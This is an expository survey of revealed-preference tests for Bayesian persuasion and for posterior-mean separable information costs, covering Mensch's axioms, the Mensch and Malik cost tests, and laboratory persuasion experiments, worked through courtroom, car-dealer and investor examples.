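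The sender's total payoff across the menus is therefore unchanged. If the observed signals were optimal, the new signals could not raise the payoff in any menu. With the total unchanged, they could not lower it in any menu either, so they would also be optimal. But in the second and third menus, some of the new messages leave the receiver at the prior, where the sender would strictly gain by informing her. This contradicts optimality, so no single sender can explain all three menus.

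Mensch's second axiom, *No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals*, rules out every rearrangement of this kind. One may take decisions from any number of menus, in any proportions, and assign them new posteriors at which the receiver would still choose the same actions. The data violate the axiom if this can be done so that

1. the average posterior within each menu does not change
2. each action, across all the menus, is chosen as often as before in each state
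3. some decisions now occur at the prior, in a menu where the data show an informative signal.

The only posteriors the analyst needs to test are the prior and the corners of each region of beliefs where an action is optimal. These regions have flat sides, and any belief in one is a weighted average of its corners. The sender's expected payoff from the action is linear in the belief, so testing the corners covers the rest of the region. Mensch takes this step from earlier work by Elliot Lipnowski and Laurent Mathevet. With two states, the corners are the two ends of the range in which the action is optimal.

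The paper's first theorem is that the data are consistent with persuasion by a sender who strictly gains from it if and only if they satisfy both axioms. The argument above shows that the second axiom is necessary. The proof that the axioms are sufficient uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The lemma implies that either some rearrangement violates the second axiom or some set of numbers can serve as the payoffs of a sender who fits the data.

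The four-action example shows how the two possibilities exclude each other. Write V(b, p) for the sender's expected payoff from b at posterior p. By concavification, the observed signal is optimal only if there is a line L(p) that touches the sender's payoff at the observed posteriors and is nowhere below it. The payoff at the prior must be strictly lower than the line, and since the units of V are arbitrary, one can set the gap to at least 1. A suitable sender would therefore need

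V(b, 0.4) = L(0.4)

V(b, 0.2) ≤ L(0.2)

V(b, 0.5) ≤ L(0.5) − 1.

Adding one third of the second line to two thirds of the third gives V(b, 0.4) ≤ L(0.4) − 2/3, because V(b, p) and L(p) are both linear in p. This contradicts the first line. The multipliers, 1/3 and 2/3, are the probabilities from the split that ruled out every sender.

The whole test can be run as a linear program, which finds either a sender that fits the data or a rearrangement that rules out every sender. The hard part is listing the corners, because their number can grow very quickly with the number of states. If the number of states is fixed, computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem. Mensch also extends the test to data in which the prior changes from menu to menu.

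### What the data reveal about the sender

If a linear program finds one sender whose payoffs fit the data, many others usually fit too. Mensch shows that the payoffs consistent with a dataset form a convex set. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number doesn't affect the fit, nor does adding an amount that depends on the state but not on the action. If the receiver never chooses an action, the sender's payoff from it can be lowered without limit, and if the action is never optimal for the receiver, the sender's payoff from it can be anything.

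Even for actions the receiver does choose, the data can leave the sender's payoffs highly ambiguous. In the courtroom, we can set the sender's payoff from an acquittal to 0 in both states without loss of generality. Let g be the payoff from convicting a guilty defendant and h the payoff from convicting an innocent one. Convictions of 30 guilty and 30 innocent people are consistent with any sender for whom h ≥ 0 and g + h > 0. If h were negative, the sender would prefer to have the innocent acquitted, and if g + h were zero or less, the sender would do at least as well by providing no information.

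The prosecutor has g = h = 1. But a sender with g = −1 and h = 2, who wants innocent people convicted and would prefer guilty ones to go free, fits the data equally well. This sender accepts the guilty convictions because the judge will not convict any innocent people without them. The two senders would behave differently if the judge were stricter and convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.75. The prosecutor would still persuade her and get 40 convictions. The other sender would stay silent, because persuading her would require three guilty convictions for each innocent one.

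The analyst can also test whether the data fit a sender who, like the prosecutor, does not care about the state. A rearrangement now only has to preserve how often the receiver chooses each action overall, so more rearrangements count as violations and the test is stricter. Mensch's second theorem shows that this modified axiom and NIAS are again necessary and sufficient for the data to fit such a sender.

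Suppose the judge convicts all 30 guilty defendants and acquits all 70 innocent ones. These verdicts could be explained by a sender who wants the guilty convicted and the innocent acquitted, but not by one who cares only about the number of convictions. To see why, we can regroup the defendants: 15 guilty and 15 innocent, whom the judge convicts; 15 guilty and 35 innocent, whom she acquits with her belief at the prior of 0.3; and 20 innocent, whom she acquits because she is certain they are innocent. The judge still convicts 30 defendants and acquits 70, but her belief is now at the prior for half of them.

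Richer data can identify the sender more precisely. Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, recovers every parameter of the model from the receiver's choices, or from her ranking of menus before she receives any information. Mensch notes that the version based on observed choices needs data on every finite menu, whereas the linear program works with whatever menus are on record. Higashi, Ozbek and Takeoka (2025), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion*, start instead from the sender's choices. Their sender decides which menu to give the receiver before acquiring information, and these decisions reveal what the information costs the sender. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

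### A stricter test for the linear case

The linear case also requires the sender's payoffs to be affine in the state, so data can pass the general test and still be inconsistent with every such sender. For example, suppose a car dealer has 24 potential buyers, eight in each of the states 0, 1/2 and 1. As before, each buys if the expected match is at least 0.6.

| Match x | Walk away | Buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
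| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |
| Average match | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The last row gives the revealed posterior means. NIAS now requires each action to be optimal at its revealed posterior mean. Each action meets this condition because 0.25 is below the threshold and 0.75 is above it.

Under the general test, the data fit a sender who loses 1 whenever a person with a perfect match walks away, and nothing otherwise. No such person walks away in the data, so the sender loses nothing. With no information, the expected match would be 0.5, everyone would walk away, and the sender would lose 8.

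No sender with affine payoffs fits the observed choice. Only the difference between the sender's two payoffs matters, so we can set the sender's payoff when a person walks away to 0 and let D be the payoff from a sale at an average match of 0.75. The observed signal yields 12D and silence yields 0, so D must be positive. But the sender could have persuaded 14 people to buy at the same average match by pooling all eight people in state 1 with five in state 1/2 and one in state 0. That would have yielded 14D, which is more than 12D because D is positive.

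The sender who fits the general test has no reason to prefer the 14 sales, because both pools contain every perfect match. This sender loses 0, 0 and 1 from a walk-away in the three states, and these losses do not lie on a straight line.

### Which posterior means to check

To test many menus at once, the analyst again needs a finite list of alternatives. In the linear case, the posterior means at which an action is optimal form an interval. Mensch proves that checking the ends of that interval and any possible states inside it is enough. For the car buyer, the list is 0, 0.5 and 0.6 for walking away, and 0.6 and 1 for buying.

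The states have to be on the list because feasibility is harder to satisfy here. A person who knows that the match is exactly 1/2 has a posterior mean between 0 and 0.6, but no further information could move it to 0 or 0.6.

No other points are necessary. Any posterior mean between two neighbours on the list can be split between them without changing the receiver's action, the sender's expected payoff or the slack at either neighbour. There are no possible states between the neighbours, so the area under the prior's cumulative distribution rises in a straight line there, while the area under the posterior means' cumulative distribution is convex. The slack is the first area minus the second, so it is concave. Since it is not negative at either neighbour, it cannot be negative between them.

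The list is usually short. If there are ten states and ten actions, and no two actions are identical, it has at most about 30 entries, while the general test may have to handle an enormous number of corners.

### When silence is strictly worse

Strict gain is harder to recognise in the linear case. In the general test, the sender can always inform the receiver further after a message that leaves her at the prior. In the linear case, a message that leaves her at the prior mean, z0, may have told her that the state is exactly z0, in which case she has nothing more to learn.

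Mensch's Proposition 6 settles when the sender strictly gains, using the price function Λ that certifies the optimal signal. The sender's best payoff equals the average of Λ under the prior, and silence pays φ(z0). These are connected by

E_F0[Λ] ≥ Λ(z0) ≥ φ(z0).

The first inequality holds because Λ is convex. It is an equality only if Λ is a straight line, because the prior gives positive probability to both 0 and 1. The second inequality is an equality only if Λ touches φ at z0. So the sender strictly gains if and only if Λ bends somewhere or lies above φ at the prior mean.

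The dealer who earns 1 per sale is an example of the latter. In the three-state case, the best signal reveals a match of 0 to four people and pools the other 20, whose average is 0.6. The price function is the straight line z/0.6. It equals 0.83 at the prior mean of 0.5, while the dealer earns nothing by staying silent.

For an example in which Λ bends, take an investor who can short an asset priced at 1/2, stay out of the market, or buy. The asset's value x is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the three actions pay 1/2 − x, 0 and x − 1/2. At a posterior mean of 1/2 the investor stays out. An adviser whose payoff equals the investor's profit has the reduced payoff

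φ(z) = |z − 1/2|.

Silence yields 0. Full disclosure yields 1/2 in two of the three states, or 1/3 on average. Since φ is convex, it can serve as its own price function. Its kink at 1/2 is allowed because the slack under full disclosure is zero there. Full disclosure is optimal and strictly better than silence, even though a third of the messages lead to a posterior mean of exactly z0.

An analyst who took the general axiom and simply replaced "posterior" with "posterior mean" would reject this adviser, and wrongly.

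### The modified axiom

The axiom for the linear case, *No Balanced Prior/Outer-Point Signals over Means*, adds a condition on the slack. Again one looks for feasible rearrangements that leave unchanged, in total across menus, how often the receiver chooses each action and the average state when she does. The data fail if, in some menu with an informative signal, the rearranged distribution both

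- puts weight on z0, and
- has positive slack at every point strictly between 0 and 1.

Together, these two properties rule out a strict gain. The rearrangement leaves the sender's total payoff unchanged, so if the observed signals were optimal, the new ones are too, and each has a price function Λ. Because slack is positive throughout the interior, Λ is a straight line, and it touches φ at z0 because the new distribution puts weight there. By Proposition 6, the sender then gains nothing over silence, which contradicts the assumption that the sender informs only for a strict gain.

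Mensch's informal explanation of the axiom gets one step backwards, stating that positive slack ensures that Λ is *not* affine. The price-function theorem requires Λ to be affine where slack is positive, and the proof that constructs a sender from the axiom uses this correct version.

The slack condition also has a more direct explanation. If the slack is positive everywhere, the sender could spread the posterior means out a little more by replacing a small part of the weight on z0 with the observed signal's distribution of means, which by assumption gives the sender a higher payoff than silence. If the slack is zero somewhere, this may be impossible.

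In the investor example, two records show how much depends on the slack. Each covers 12 investors, four in each state. In the first, the adviser fully discloses the state, and four investors short the asset, four stay out and four buy. In the second, the adviser fully informs half of the investors in each state and tells the others nothing.

| | Full disclosure | Half informed |
| --- | --- | --- |
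| Short (mean 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Stay out (mean 1/2) | 4 | 8 |
| Buy (mean 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Slack at 1/2 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Adviser's average payoff | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Result of the test | Pass | Fail |

The revealed posterior means are 0, 1/2 and 1 in both records, and only their frequencies differ. The second record fails the test for every sender with affine payoffs, not just for this adviser. Informing half of the investors gives such a sender a payoff exactly midway between the payoffs from full disclosure and silence, so if it is better than silence, full disclosure is better still.

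The car dealer's record fails slightly less obviously, because neither of its revealed posterior means is 0.5. Its slack is positive throughout the interior (about 0.04 at 0.5), so Λ would have to be a straight line. Λ would touch the sender's payoff from walking away at 0.25, which is in the middle of the interval where people walk away. That payoff is also a straight line and cannot rise above Λ on either side of 0.25, so the two lines must coincide. Λ would then touch φ at the prior mean, and the sender would gain nothing from informing anyone.

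Mensch's third theorem states that data are consistent with persuasion in the linear case by a sender who strictly gains if and only if the data satisfy NIAS and the modified axiom. Farkas' lemma again implies that a suitable sender exists when the axiom holds. The unknowns are the intercept and slope of the sender's payoff from each action and the shape of each menu's price function. The price function may bend only at possible states where the observed slack is zero. For every menu with an informative signal, the sizes of the bends and the gap between Λ and φ at z0 must sum to at least 1, a linear inequality that covers both ways of gaining in Proposition 6.

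### What a pass or a failure means

The test assumes that the receiver's payoffs are affine. NIAS can sometimes reveal that this assumption is wrong, but often it does not. The earlier buyer's payoff from accepting is √x − 0.6, with states 0, 1/2 and 1 equally likely. If she looks up the exact match before deciding, she accepts at 1/2 and at 1. An analyst who thinks her payoff is x − 0.6 finds a revealed posterior mean of 0 for rejection and 0.75 for acceptance, which satisfies NIAS. The second axiom also holds, because a sender who earns x on each sale would want exactly these choices. The data pass the test even though the analyst has the wrong payoffs and nobody tried to persuade the buyer.

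Data that pass the test could therefore have been produced by a sender with affine payoffs, but passing does not show that a sender exists, let alone that the sender has the payoffs the linear program found.

A failed test is more informative, but it doesn't show which of several assumptions is wrong. The sender's payoff may not be affine in the state, as with the dealer's record, and the general test can check for that. The analyst may have the wrong prior or the wrong receiver payoffs, or the sender may have provided information without strictly gaining from it. Sampling error can also cause a failure, because the axioms apply to exact choice probabilities and real decisions are noisy.

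The problem is harder when the analyst knows the sender's preferences but not the receiver's. The conditions on the sender are linear inequalities when the receiver's payoffs are known, but without those payoffs the analyst doesn't know the regions of beliefs in which each action is optimal. Mensch leaves this case open.

It is also unclear how to test for persuasion with less detailed data. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, study an analyst who sees how often the receiver chooses each action, but not in which states. The analyst can still check whether *some* information would explain the choices. In the courtroom example, a Bayesian judge could have any conviction rate up to 60 per cent, so no information could explain a rate of 70 per cent. This test is a counterpart of NIAS for less detailed data, but the second axiom has no such counterpart yet.

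With full state-dependent data, the test can sometimes distinguish persuasion from its most obvious alternative, a receiver who acquires costly information herself. In Mensch's example, the second of two states has prior probability 0.3, and p is the probability the receiver assigns to it when she chooses. One menu offers her expected payoffs of 0.1 − p/3, p − 0.6 or 0, and the other replaces the first of these with 0.3 − p. Learning the state would raise her expected payoff from 0 to 0.19 with the first menu and from 0 to 0.33 with the second. If she is fully informed when she faces the first menu and uninformed when she faces the second, she cannot be acquiring costly information herself, because she would acquire it with the second menu, where it is worth more, if she did so with the first. A sender who wants her informed only when she faces the first menu would explain the data. Conversely,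 the four-action data that no sender could have produced are consistent with a receiver who acquires costly information.

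## Testing whether information costs depend only on the expected state

Choices that seem to result from a sender's signal may instead come from someone who acquired the information herself. In models of *rational inattention*, she chooses any signal, incurs a cost that depends on the signal, sees the message, and takes the best action on the menu. The analyst sees the same state-dependent choice data as before, but now has to infer her information costs.

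### Why buying information resembles persuasion

Let W(z) be the decision-maker's expected payoff from the best action on the menu when her posterior mean is z. For the car buyer with an alternative worth 0.6, W(z) is the larger of z and 0.6. W is convex because it is the maximum of several straight lines, so free information never hurts her.

A cost is *posterior-mean separable* if there is a function c(z) such that a signal with distribution G of posterior means costs

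c(z0) − E_G[c(z)].

Learning nothing then costs nothing. If c is concave, as it usually is, more informative signals cost more. The decision-maker chooses G to maximise

E_G[W(z) + c(z)] − c(z0),

and G must again be a mean-preserving contraction of the prior. The last term is a constant, so this is the sender's reduced problem with W(z) + c(z) in place of φ(z), and a price function can certify the solution.

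The same method works for whole posteriors. A cost is *posterior separable* if it is the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty H(p), where p is the whole posterior. The decision-maker then maximises the average of her decision payoff plus H(p), and concavification solves this problem. De Oliveira and Mensch (2025) point out in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* that this is a large part of why economists use such costs. Every posterior-mean separable cost is also posterior separable, but the converse fails when there are more than two states.

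### Paying to reduce variance

Suppose information costs k times the expected reduction in the variance of the state. The prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means, so the expected reduction is the variance of the posterior means, E[z²] − z0². The cost is therefore posterior-mean separable, with c(z) = −kz², even though the variance of a single posterior is not a function of its mean.

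If the car buyer faces this cost and the prior is uniform on [0, 1], she maximises the average of max(z, 0.6) − kz².

| k | What she learns | Posterior means | How often she buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Whether x is above 0.633 | 0.317 and 0.817 | 37% |
| 1 | Whether x is above 0.7 | 0.35 and 0.85 | 30% |
| 2 | A noisier signal | 0.475 and 0.725 | 10% |
| 2.5 or more | Nothing | 0.5 | Never |

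For k between 1 and 2.5, one straight line touches both pieces of the objective, at 0.6 − 1/(4k) and 0.6 + 1/(4k). For k below 1, those points are more than 0.5 apart, and no signal can produce them under a uniform prior. The buyer then learns whether the state is above or below a cutoff, where the price function has a kink. As k falls to zero, the cutoff approaches 0.6.

### Trading posterior means between menus

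*Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, by Jeffrey Mensch and Komal Malik, gives a test for whether any c(z) can explain a set of choices. The analyst knows the prior and the decision-maker's payoffs, which are affine in the state. The test uses two axioms. The first is No Improving Action Switches, applied to revealed posterior means. The second, No Improving Posterior Mean Cycles, adapts an axiom that Denti (2022) introduced in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* for costs on whole posteriors.

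The new axiom works because the total cost of information depends only on how often each posterior mean occurs. The analyst may take decisions from any menus, in any proportions, and trade their posterior means between menus. Each mean still occurs equally often in total, so the trade leaves the total cost unchanged for any c. If the decision-maker could then choose decisions with a higher total payoff, at least one of the observed signals was not optimal.

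Mensch's receiver who is fully informed at low stakes and uninformed at high stakes fails the test, because swapping the two signals would raise her total payoff without changing the total cost.

A signal must also be able to produce each menu's new distribution. With whole posteriors, this requires only that the trade leave the average of each menu's posteriors unchanged. With posterior means, the analyst must also track which states each mean comes from.

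### Why the slack matters

In an example from Mensch and Malik, the state is 0 or 1 with probability 0.49 each, and 0.4 or 0.6 with probability 0.01 each. The decision payoff plus c(z) is 2 at z = 0 and z = 1, 1 at z = 0.3 and z = 0.7, and 1.02 at z = 0.5, and it is linear between these points. The best signal reveals the states 0 and 1 and pools 0.4 with 0.6. The pool yields only 1.02, but no signal can move the expected state to 0 or 1 when the true state is 0.4 or 0.6. If the prior were instead split equally between 0 and 1, learning the state would yield 2, so staying at 0.5 would be a mistake.

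A test that ignored this difference could reject choices that are perfectly optimal. Take an investor with the same 49–1–1–49 prior, who can short an asset priced at 1/2, buy it, or stay out and earn 0.15. She pays 0.2 times the reduction in variance. Whether she trades one unit or all her payoffs are doubled, she does best to reveal 0 and 1 and pool the middle states. Now trade two decisions from each menu:

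| Menu | Posterior means before | Posterior means after | Payoff before | Payoff after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double stakes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Single stakes | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The trade would raise the payoff without changing the average within each menu or the total cost. But it is impossible, because the investor's two double-stakes decisions at 0.5 came from the states 0.4 and 0.6, so she has not made a mistake.

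The slack function captures this restriction. In the data it is zero from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, so no message mixes states on opposite sides of 0.4 or of 0.6. The axiom lets the analyst suppose that the decisions drawn from a menu arose under a different prior, as long as that prior uses only states that were originally possible and the slack remains zero wherever it was zero in the data. Decisions at 0.5 must then come from 0.4 and 0.6, which rules out the trade. Under any permitted prior, the drawn decisions can still be shown optimal with the old price function, so a trade that raised the payoff would contradict their optimality.

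The same restriction weakens a prediction about incentives. Denti showed that when information becomes more valuable, the decision-maker's new posteriors cannot lie strictly inside the range spanned by her old ones. Mensch and Malik find that for posterior means, this holds only between old means where the slack under the new signal is positive throughout the interval. The investor's mean of 0.5 lies between 0 and 1, and it remains after her stakes double.

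### From the axioms to a cost function

Mensch and Malik prove that some posterior-mean separable cost explains the data if and only if both axioms hold. As in the test for persuasion, Farkas' lemma turns the absence of a contradiction into a solution. It supplies a price function Λ for each menu, with kinks only at possible states where the slack is zero. One can then set

c(z) = the smallest value of Λ(z) − W(z) across the menus.

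With this choice, W + c is at most Λ in every menu, and the inequalities from Farkas' lemma make the two equal at the observed posterior means. The observed signals are therefore optimal. The theorem also holds with infinitely many states and actions, under technical conditions.

The function c is not unique. Adding a straight line to it does not change the cost of any signal, and limited data are usually consistent with functions that differ more substantially. The theorem does not require c to be concave.

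In an example with four equally likely states, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the menu offers payoffs of 1/4 − x/2, 1/8 or x/2 − 1/4. Mensch and Malik choose a c that is 0 at z = 1/6 and z = 5/6 but −10 at z = 1/2. The decision-maker then learns only whether the state is in the lower or upper pair. This information costs −10, so she is effectively paid to acquire it.

When costs depend on whole posteriors, replacing the function with its concave closure removes such oddities. This doesn't change the decision-maker's choices, because she would acquire any extra information worth its cost anyway. When costs depend only on posterior means, that extra information may not exist, so the replacement can change her choices. In the example, the concave closure makes it better to reveal 0 and 1 and pool the middle states, for a payoff of 0.174 instead of 0.167.

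Mensch and Malik defend non-concave functions as a way to represent the difficulty of telling similar states apart. But a concave c that is 0 between 1/6 and 5/6 and falls steeply outside that range also explains the choices in the example. The original c would also fail if the data included a menu with only one action, because it implies that the decision-maker would acquire information even with nothing to decide. A linear-programming check can establish that a concave c exists, but no necessary and sufficient condition is yet known.

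### Entropy costs fail the test on means

The most familiar information cost is the expected reduction in *entropy*, where entropy is −Σ p ln p over the states. This cost is posterior separable, so choices that are optimal under it always pass Denti's test, but they can fail the test on means.

In Mensch and Malik's example, the states 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely. Each of two menus contains a safe action worth ln 22, about 3.09, and two risky actions, one best in low states and the other in high states. The payoffs of the risky actions vary more with the state in the second menu. Under the entropy cost, both menus lead to posterior means of 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, but with different frequencies. The table shows 456 decisions from each menu.

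| | Mean 1/6 | Mean 1/2 | Mean 5/6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First menu, observed | 171 | 114 | 171 |
| Second menu, observed | 220 | 16 | 220 |
| First menu, after the trade | 163 | 130 | 163 |
| Second menu, after the trade | 228 | 0 | 228 |

(The article prints the new probability of each outer mean in the first menu as 163/486. It should be 163/456, so that the three probabilities sum to one.)

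The trade moves 16 safe choices from the second menu to the first. At an outer mean, the best risky action yields about 3.58 in the first menu and 3.84 in the second, so the first menu loses about 7.8 in total and the second gains about 11.9. The slack is positive throughout the interior in both observed records, so the trade is feasible and the data fail the test.

A posterior mean of 1/2 corresponds to a different belief in each menu. When the decision-maker takes the safe action from the first menu, she assigns probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the three states. When she takes it from the second menu, the probabilities are 4/27, 19/27 and 4/27. The first belief has about 0.06 less entropy than the prior and the second about 0.29 less, so a single number c(1/2) cannot equal both reductions.

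Passing the test on means implies passing Denti's test whenever payoffs depend only on the mean, so an analyst can run the two in sequence. Data that pass only Denti's test are still consistent with an optimal choice of information, but the analyst has to work with whole posteriors. Explaining data that fail both may require a broader class of costs. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) builds costs from how much the distribution of messages varies across states, with posterior-separable costs as a special case. Bordoli and Iijima (2025) derive another class that departs from posterior separability to accommodate recent experimental evidence.

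### Menus with two actions

The test is easier when every menu has at most two actions, because each menu then has at most two revealed posterior means. Either the slack is positive throughout the interior, or the decision-maker has learned which side of a cutoff the state is on, perhaps with randomisation at the cutoff.

In the car buyer example with k = 2, the slack is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the analyst can use Denti's axiom with posterior means in place of posteriors. With k = 0.5, the slack is zero at 0.633. The analyst then has to check only that any imagined prior preserves the average state on each side of that cutoff, and that no trade under such priors raises the total payoff.

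### When the prior changes

So far, c may differ across priors. *Uniform* posterior-mean separability is the stronger hypothesis that c is the same for every prior. A cost of k per unit of variance removed satisfies it, but a cost based on the share of prior variance removed does not, because the same reduction then costs more when the prior variance is smaller.

To test the stronger hypothesis, the analyst records the prior for each menu and allows trades between decisions made under different priors. Mensch and Malik show that the two axioms, extended in this way, are still necessary and sufficient.

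The hypothesis also predicts that if the prior changes, the decision-maker can keep using the same posterior means, in new proportions, provided that they are still feasible and the slack is still zero wherever it was before. Suppose the car buyer has k = 2 and the prior mean rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If her old posterior means are still feasible, her posterior mean is again 0.475 or 0.725, but it is now the higher one 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. With k = 0.5, the prediction applies only to priors that leave the average state on each side of 0.633 unchanged.

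### Telling costly attention from persuasion

*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* gives two examples showing that neither explanation includes the other. Both examples have two states, so the posterior mean is a probability p, and testing means is equivalent to testing whole posteriors.

No attention cost can explain a receiver who is informed only at low stakes, but a sender's choice of signal can. Suppose the prior is 0.3. At low stakes, the receiver chooses one action when p = 0 and another when p = 1. If the sender gets 1 − 2p from the first action and 0 from the second, the sender earns 0.7 by revealing the state and 0.4 by staying silent. At high stakes, the receiver takes a single action at the prior. If the sender gets p from that action, 0.2 when the receiver declines to act, and 0 from the remaining action, silence earns the sender 0.3 and no signal earns more.

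The four-action data, where the receiver chooses b at p = 0.4 and c at p = 0.8, give the opposite result. Suppose she can move her belief anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 for free, while H falls by 5 for each unit p moves outside that range. The observed signal gives her 0.675, compared with 0.65 from no information, and no other signal gives her more.

The two tests disagree because splitting the belief of 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.5 costs a sender nothing but wastes money for a person who pays for her own information. She would take the same action at both new beliefs, but reaching 0.2 a third of the time would raise the cost of that message by 1/3.

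Many records fit both explanations. The judge in the courtroom example makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, exactly as often as she would by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor's investigation is therefore worth nothing to her, but she might carry it out herself if it were free. An attention cost can thus explain her verdicts if it is zero for beliefs up to 0.5 and high enough for beliefs above 0.5. To rule out this explanation, an analyst would need either verdicts from other menus or independent evidence that the investigation was costly to her.

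## Laboratory experiments on persuasion and attention

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prior and the payoffs and can record the signal, so researchers have less to infer than they would from choice data alone. The leading persuasion experiments use this control to test whether senders find the optimal signal and whether receivers respond to it as Bayesians would.

### Three versions of the courtroom

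Three experiments closely follow the prosecutor and judge example. In each, a card or ball is red or blue, and blue is more likely. The receiver earns money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red.

In Nguyen's *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (2017), senders sort two red and three blue cards into red and blue envelopes. The receiver sees how the sender sorted them and the colour of one envelope drawn at random. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021) uses a box of three red and seven blue balls, and the sender picks one of three detectors that report a ball's colour with different accuracy. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego's *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) uses one red and two blue balls. Senders move sliders to set the probability of each message for each colour.

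| | Nguyen | Wu and Ye | Fréchette and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 84 | 92 | 384, across six treatments |
| Paid rounds | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| Signals the sender can choose | 4 | 3 | Any |
| Late choices at or near the best signal | About 70% | 70% | About 25% |

The last row mostly reflects how hard the sender's task was. In a pilot with six options and 16 paid rounds, Nguyen could not distinguish senders' choices from random ones. The main experiment had fewer options and more rounds, and senders could see the average payoff from each option so far.

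Because the menus were short, senders also did not have to work out how to make the receiver exactly indifferent, which is the most delicate part of the problem. Wu and Ye's prior is 0.3, as in the courtroom example, where the best signal gives the "guilty" result for 3/7 of the innocent. The best detector on their menu reports red for only 1/5 of the blue balls. After a red report, the ball is red with probability 0.68, so a Bayesian receiver clearly prefers to guess red. The sender then wins 44 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent under full disclosure and 60 per cent under the best unrestricted signal.

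### Senders who do not use their commitment

Senders use sliders to choose a signal. The best signal always sends "red" for a red ball and sends it half the time for a blue one. Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a signal is by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. This correlation is 0.5 for the best signal, and senders averaged 0.34.

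Choices varied widely around that average. About 25 per cent resembled the best signal, 35 per cent conveyed almost nothing, and 18 per cent revealed the colour almost completely. The rest had no clear pattern.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute many of the uninformative signals to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders act as if they could not commit. In the treatment they cite as evidence, senders first chose a signal publicly, then saw the ball and could privately revise their message. The revised message replaced the original with probability 0.2. Senders should be informative in the first stage and say "red" whatever the ball's colour in the second. On average they did roughly this, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.02, but in 30 per cent of cases they said "red" regardless in both stages.

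The same mistake has the opposite effect when senders can withhold the colour but cannot misreport it. Without commitment, the sender should reveal everything, because receivers will treat silence as bad news. With full commitment, the sender should stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, which again gives a correlation of 0.5, but the observed average was 0.77. Aversion to lying could explain why senders revealed too much here, but not why they revealed too little when they were free to lie.

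In another treatment, with 72 participants, receivers earned three times as much for correctly guessing blue as for correctly guessing red, which raised the posterior needed for persuasion from 1/2 to 3/4. Senders chose more informative signals, as the theory predicts, and 40 per cent of their choices were close to the new optimum. Another 26 per cent would have been reasonable at the old threshold but could not persuade a Bayesian receiver at the new one.

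Wu and Ye also ran a treatment with 105 participants in which a second sender, who wanted the receiver to guess blue, could respond to the first. In theory, the first sender should then reveal everything. Use of the noisy detector fell by 18 percentage points, but it was still the most common choice. The other players made enough mistakes that first senders earned as much with the noisy detector as with the fully accurate one.

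### How receivers depart from Bayesian choice

Nguyen's receivers made the predicted guess 91 per cent of the time. They could see which cards were in each envelope, so they only had to count. Wu and Ye's receivers had to work out the posterior themselves. They guessed correctly about 98 per cent of the time when the report made the colour certain, but followed a red report from the noisy detector only 86 per cent of the time.

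The departures were larger in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment. In a simplified version with two messages and 70 participants, receivers guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the posterior was above 1/2, and 11 per cent when it was below. For 89 per cent of receivers, a single personal threshold for the posterior explained more than four-fifths of their guesses, but the thresholds varied widely, and only a quarter were within five percentage points of the Bayesian one.

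For the sender, a population like this resembles a single receiver with an unknown outside option. The reduced payoff rises gradually instead of jumping at 1/2, so the sender does better with a more convincing signal than the textbook one. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the best response to their actual receivers has a correlation of 0.60, which means telling the truth about a blue ball roughly 63 per cent of the time instead of 50. On average, senders therefore departed from the textbook signal in the wrong direction.

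Receivers also reacted to the wording of the message. When the posterior for red was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62 per cent of the time after the message "red" but only 38 per cent after the message "blue". This is a problem for all models of Bayesian persuasion, not only the linear case, because they imply that wording should affect guesses only through the posterior.

Another possibility is that receivers punish senders. In a 2018 experiment by Au and Li, senders chose posteriors directly, so receivers did not need to use Bayes' rule, yet they still responded less than the theory predicts. According to Wu and Ye's summary, Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, with receivers regarding a sender who reveals little as unkind and ignoring the advice. Such a receiver cares about the signal the sender chose as well as the posterior it produced.

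*Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compares persuading people to act with paying them to act. Senders did better by persuading receivers than by paying them, apparently because receivers demanded more when the offer was money. Senders' average strategies were close to the optimum, but Fréchette and colleagues note that the design builds in some of the predicted behaviour.

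### What noise does to the theory and to the tests

Wu and Ye, like Fréchette and colleagues, model mistakes with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). Choices are random if λ is zero and approach perfect optimisation as λ grows. Players also take each other's mistakes into account.

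In the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, this model reproduces 70 to 80 per cent of the difference in informativeness between senders who could lie and senders who could only withhold information. The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers first used the data to identify four typical strategies in each treatment, and those strategies already differed between treatments.

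Noise of this kind does not affect the reduction to means, because with affine payoffs the probability of choosing each action still depends only on the posterior mean. The noise only makes the reduced payoff φ(z) smoother. The reduction fails if mistakes depend on something else, such as the wording of the message or how complicated the posterior is.

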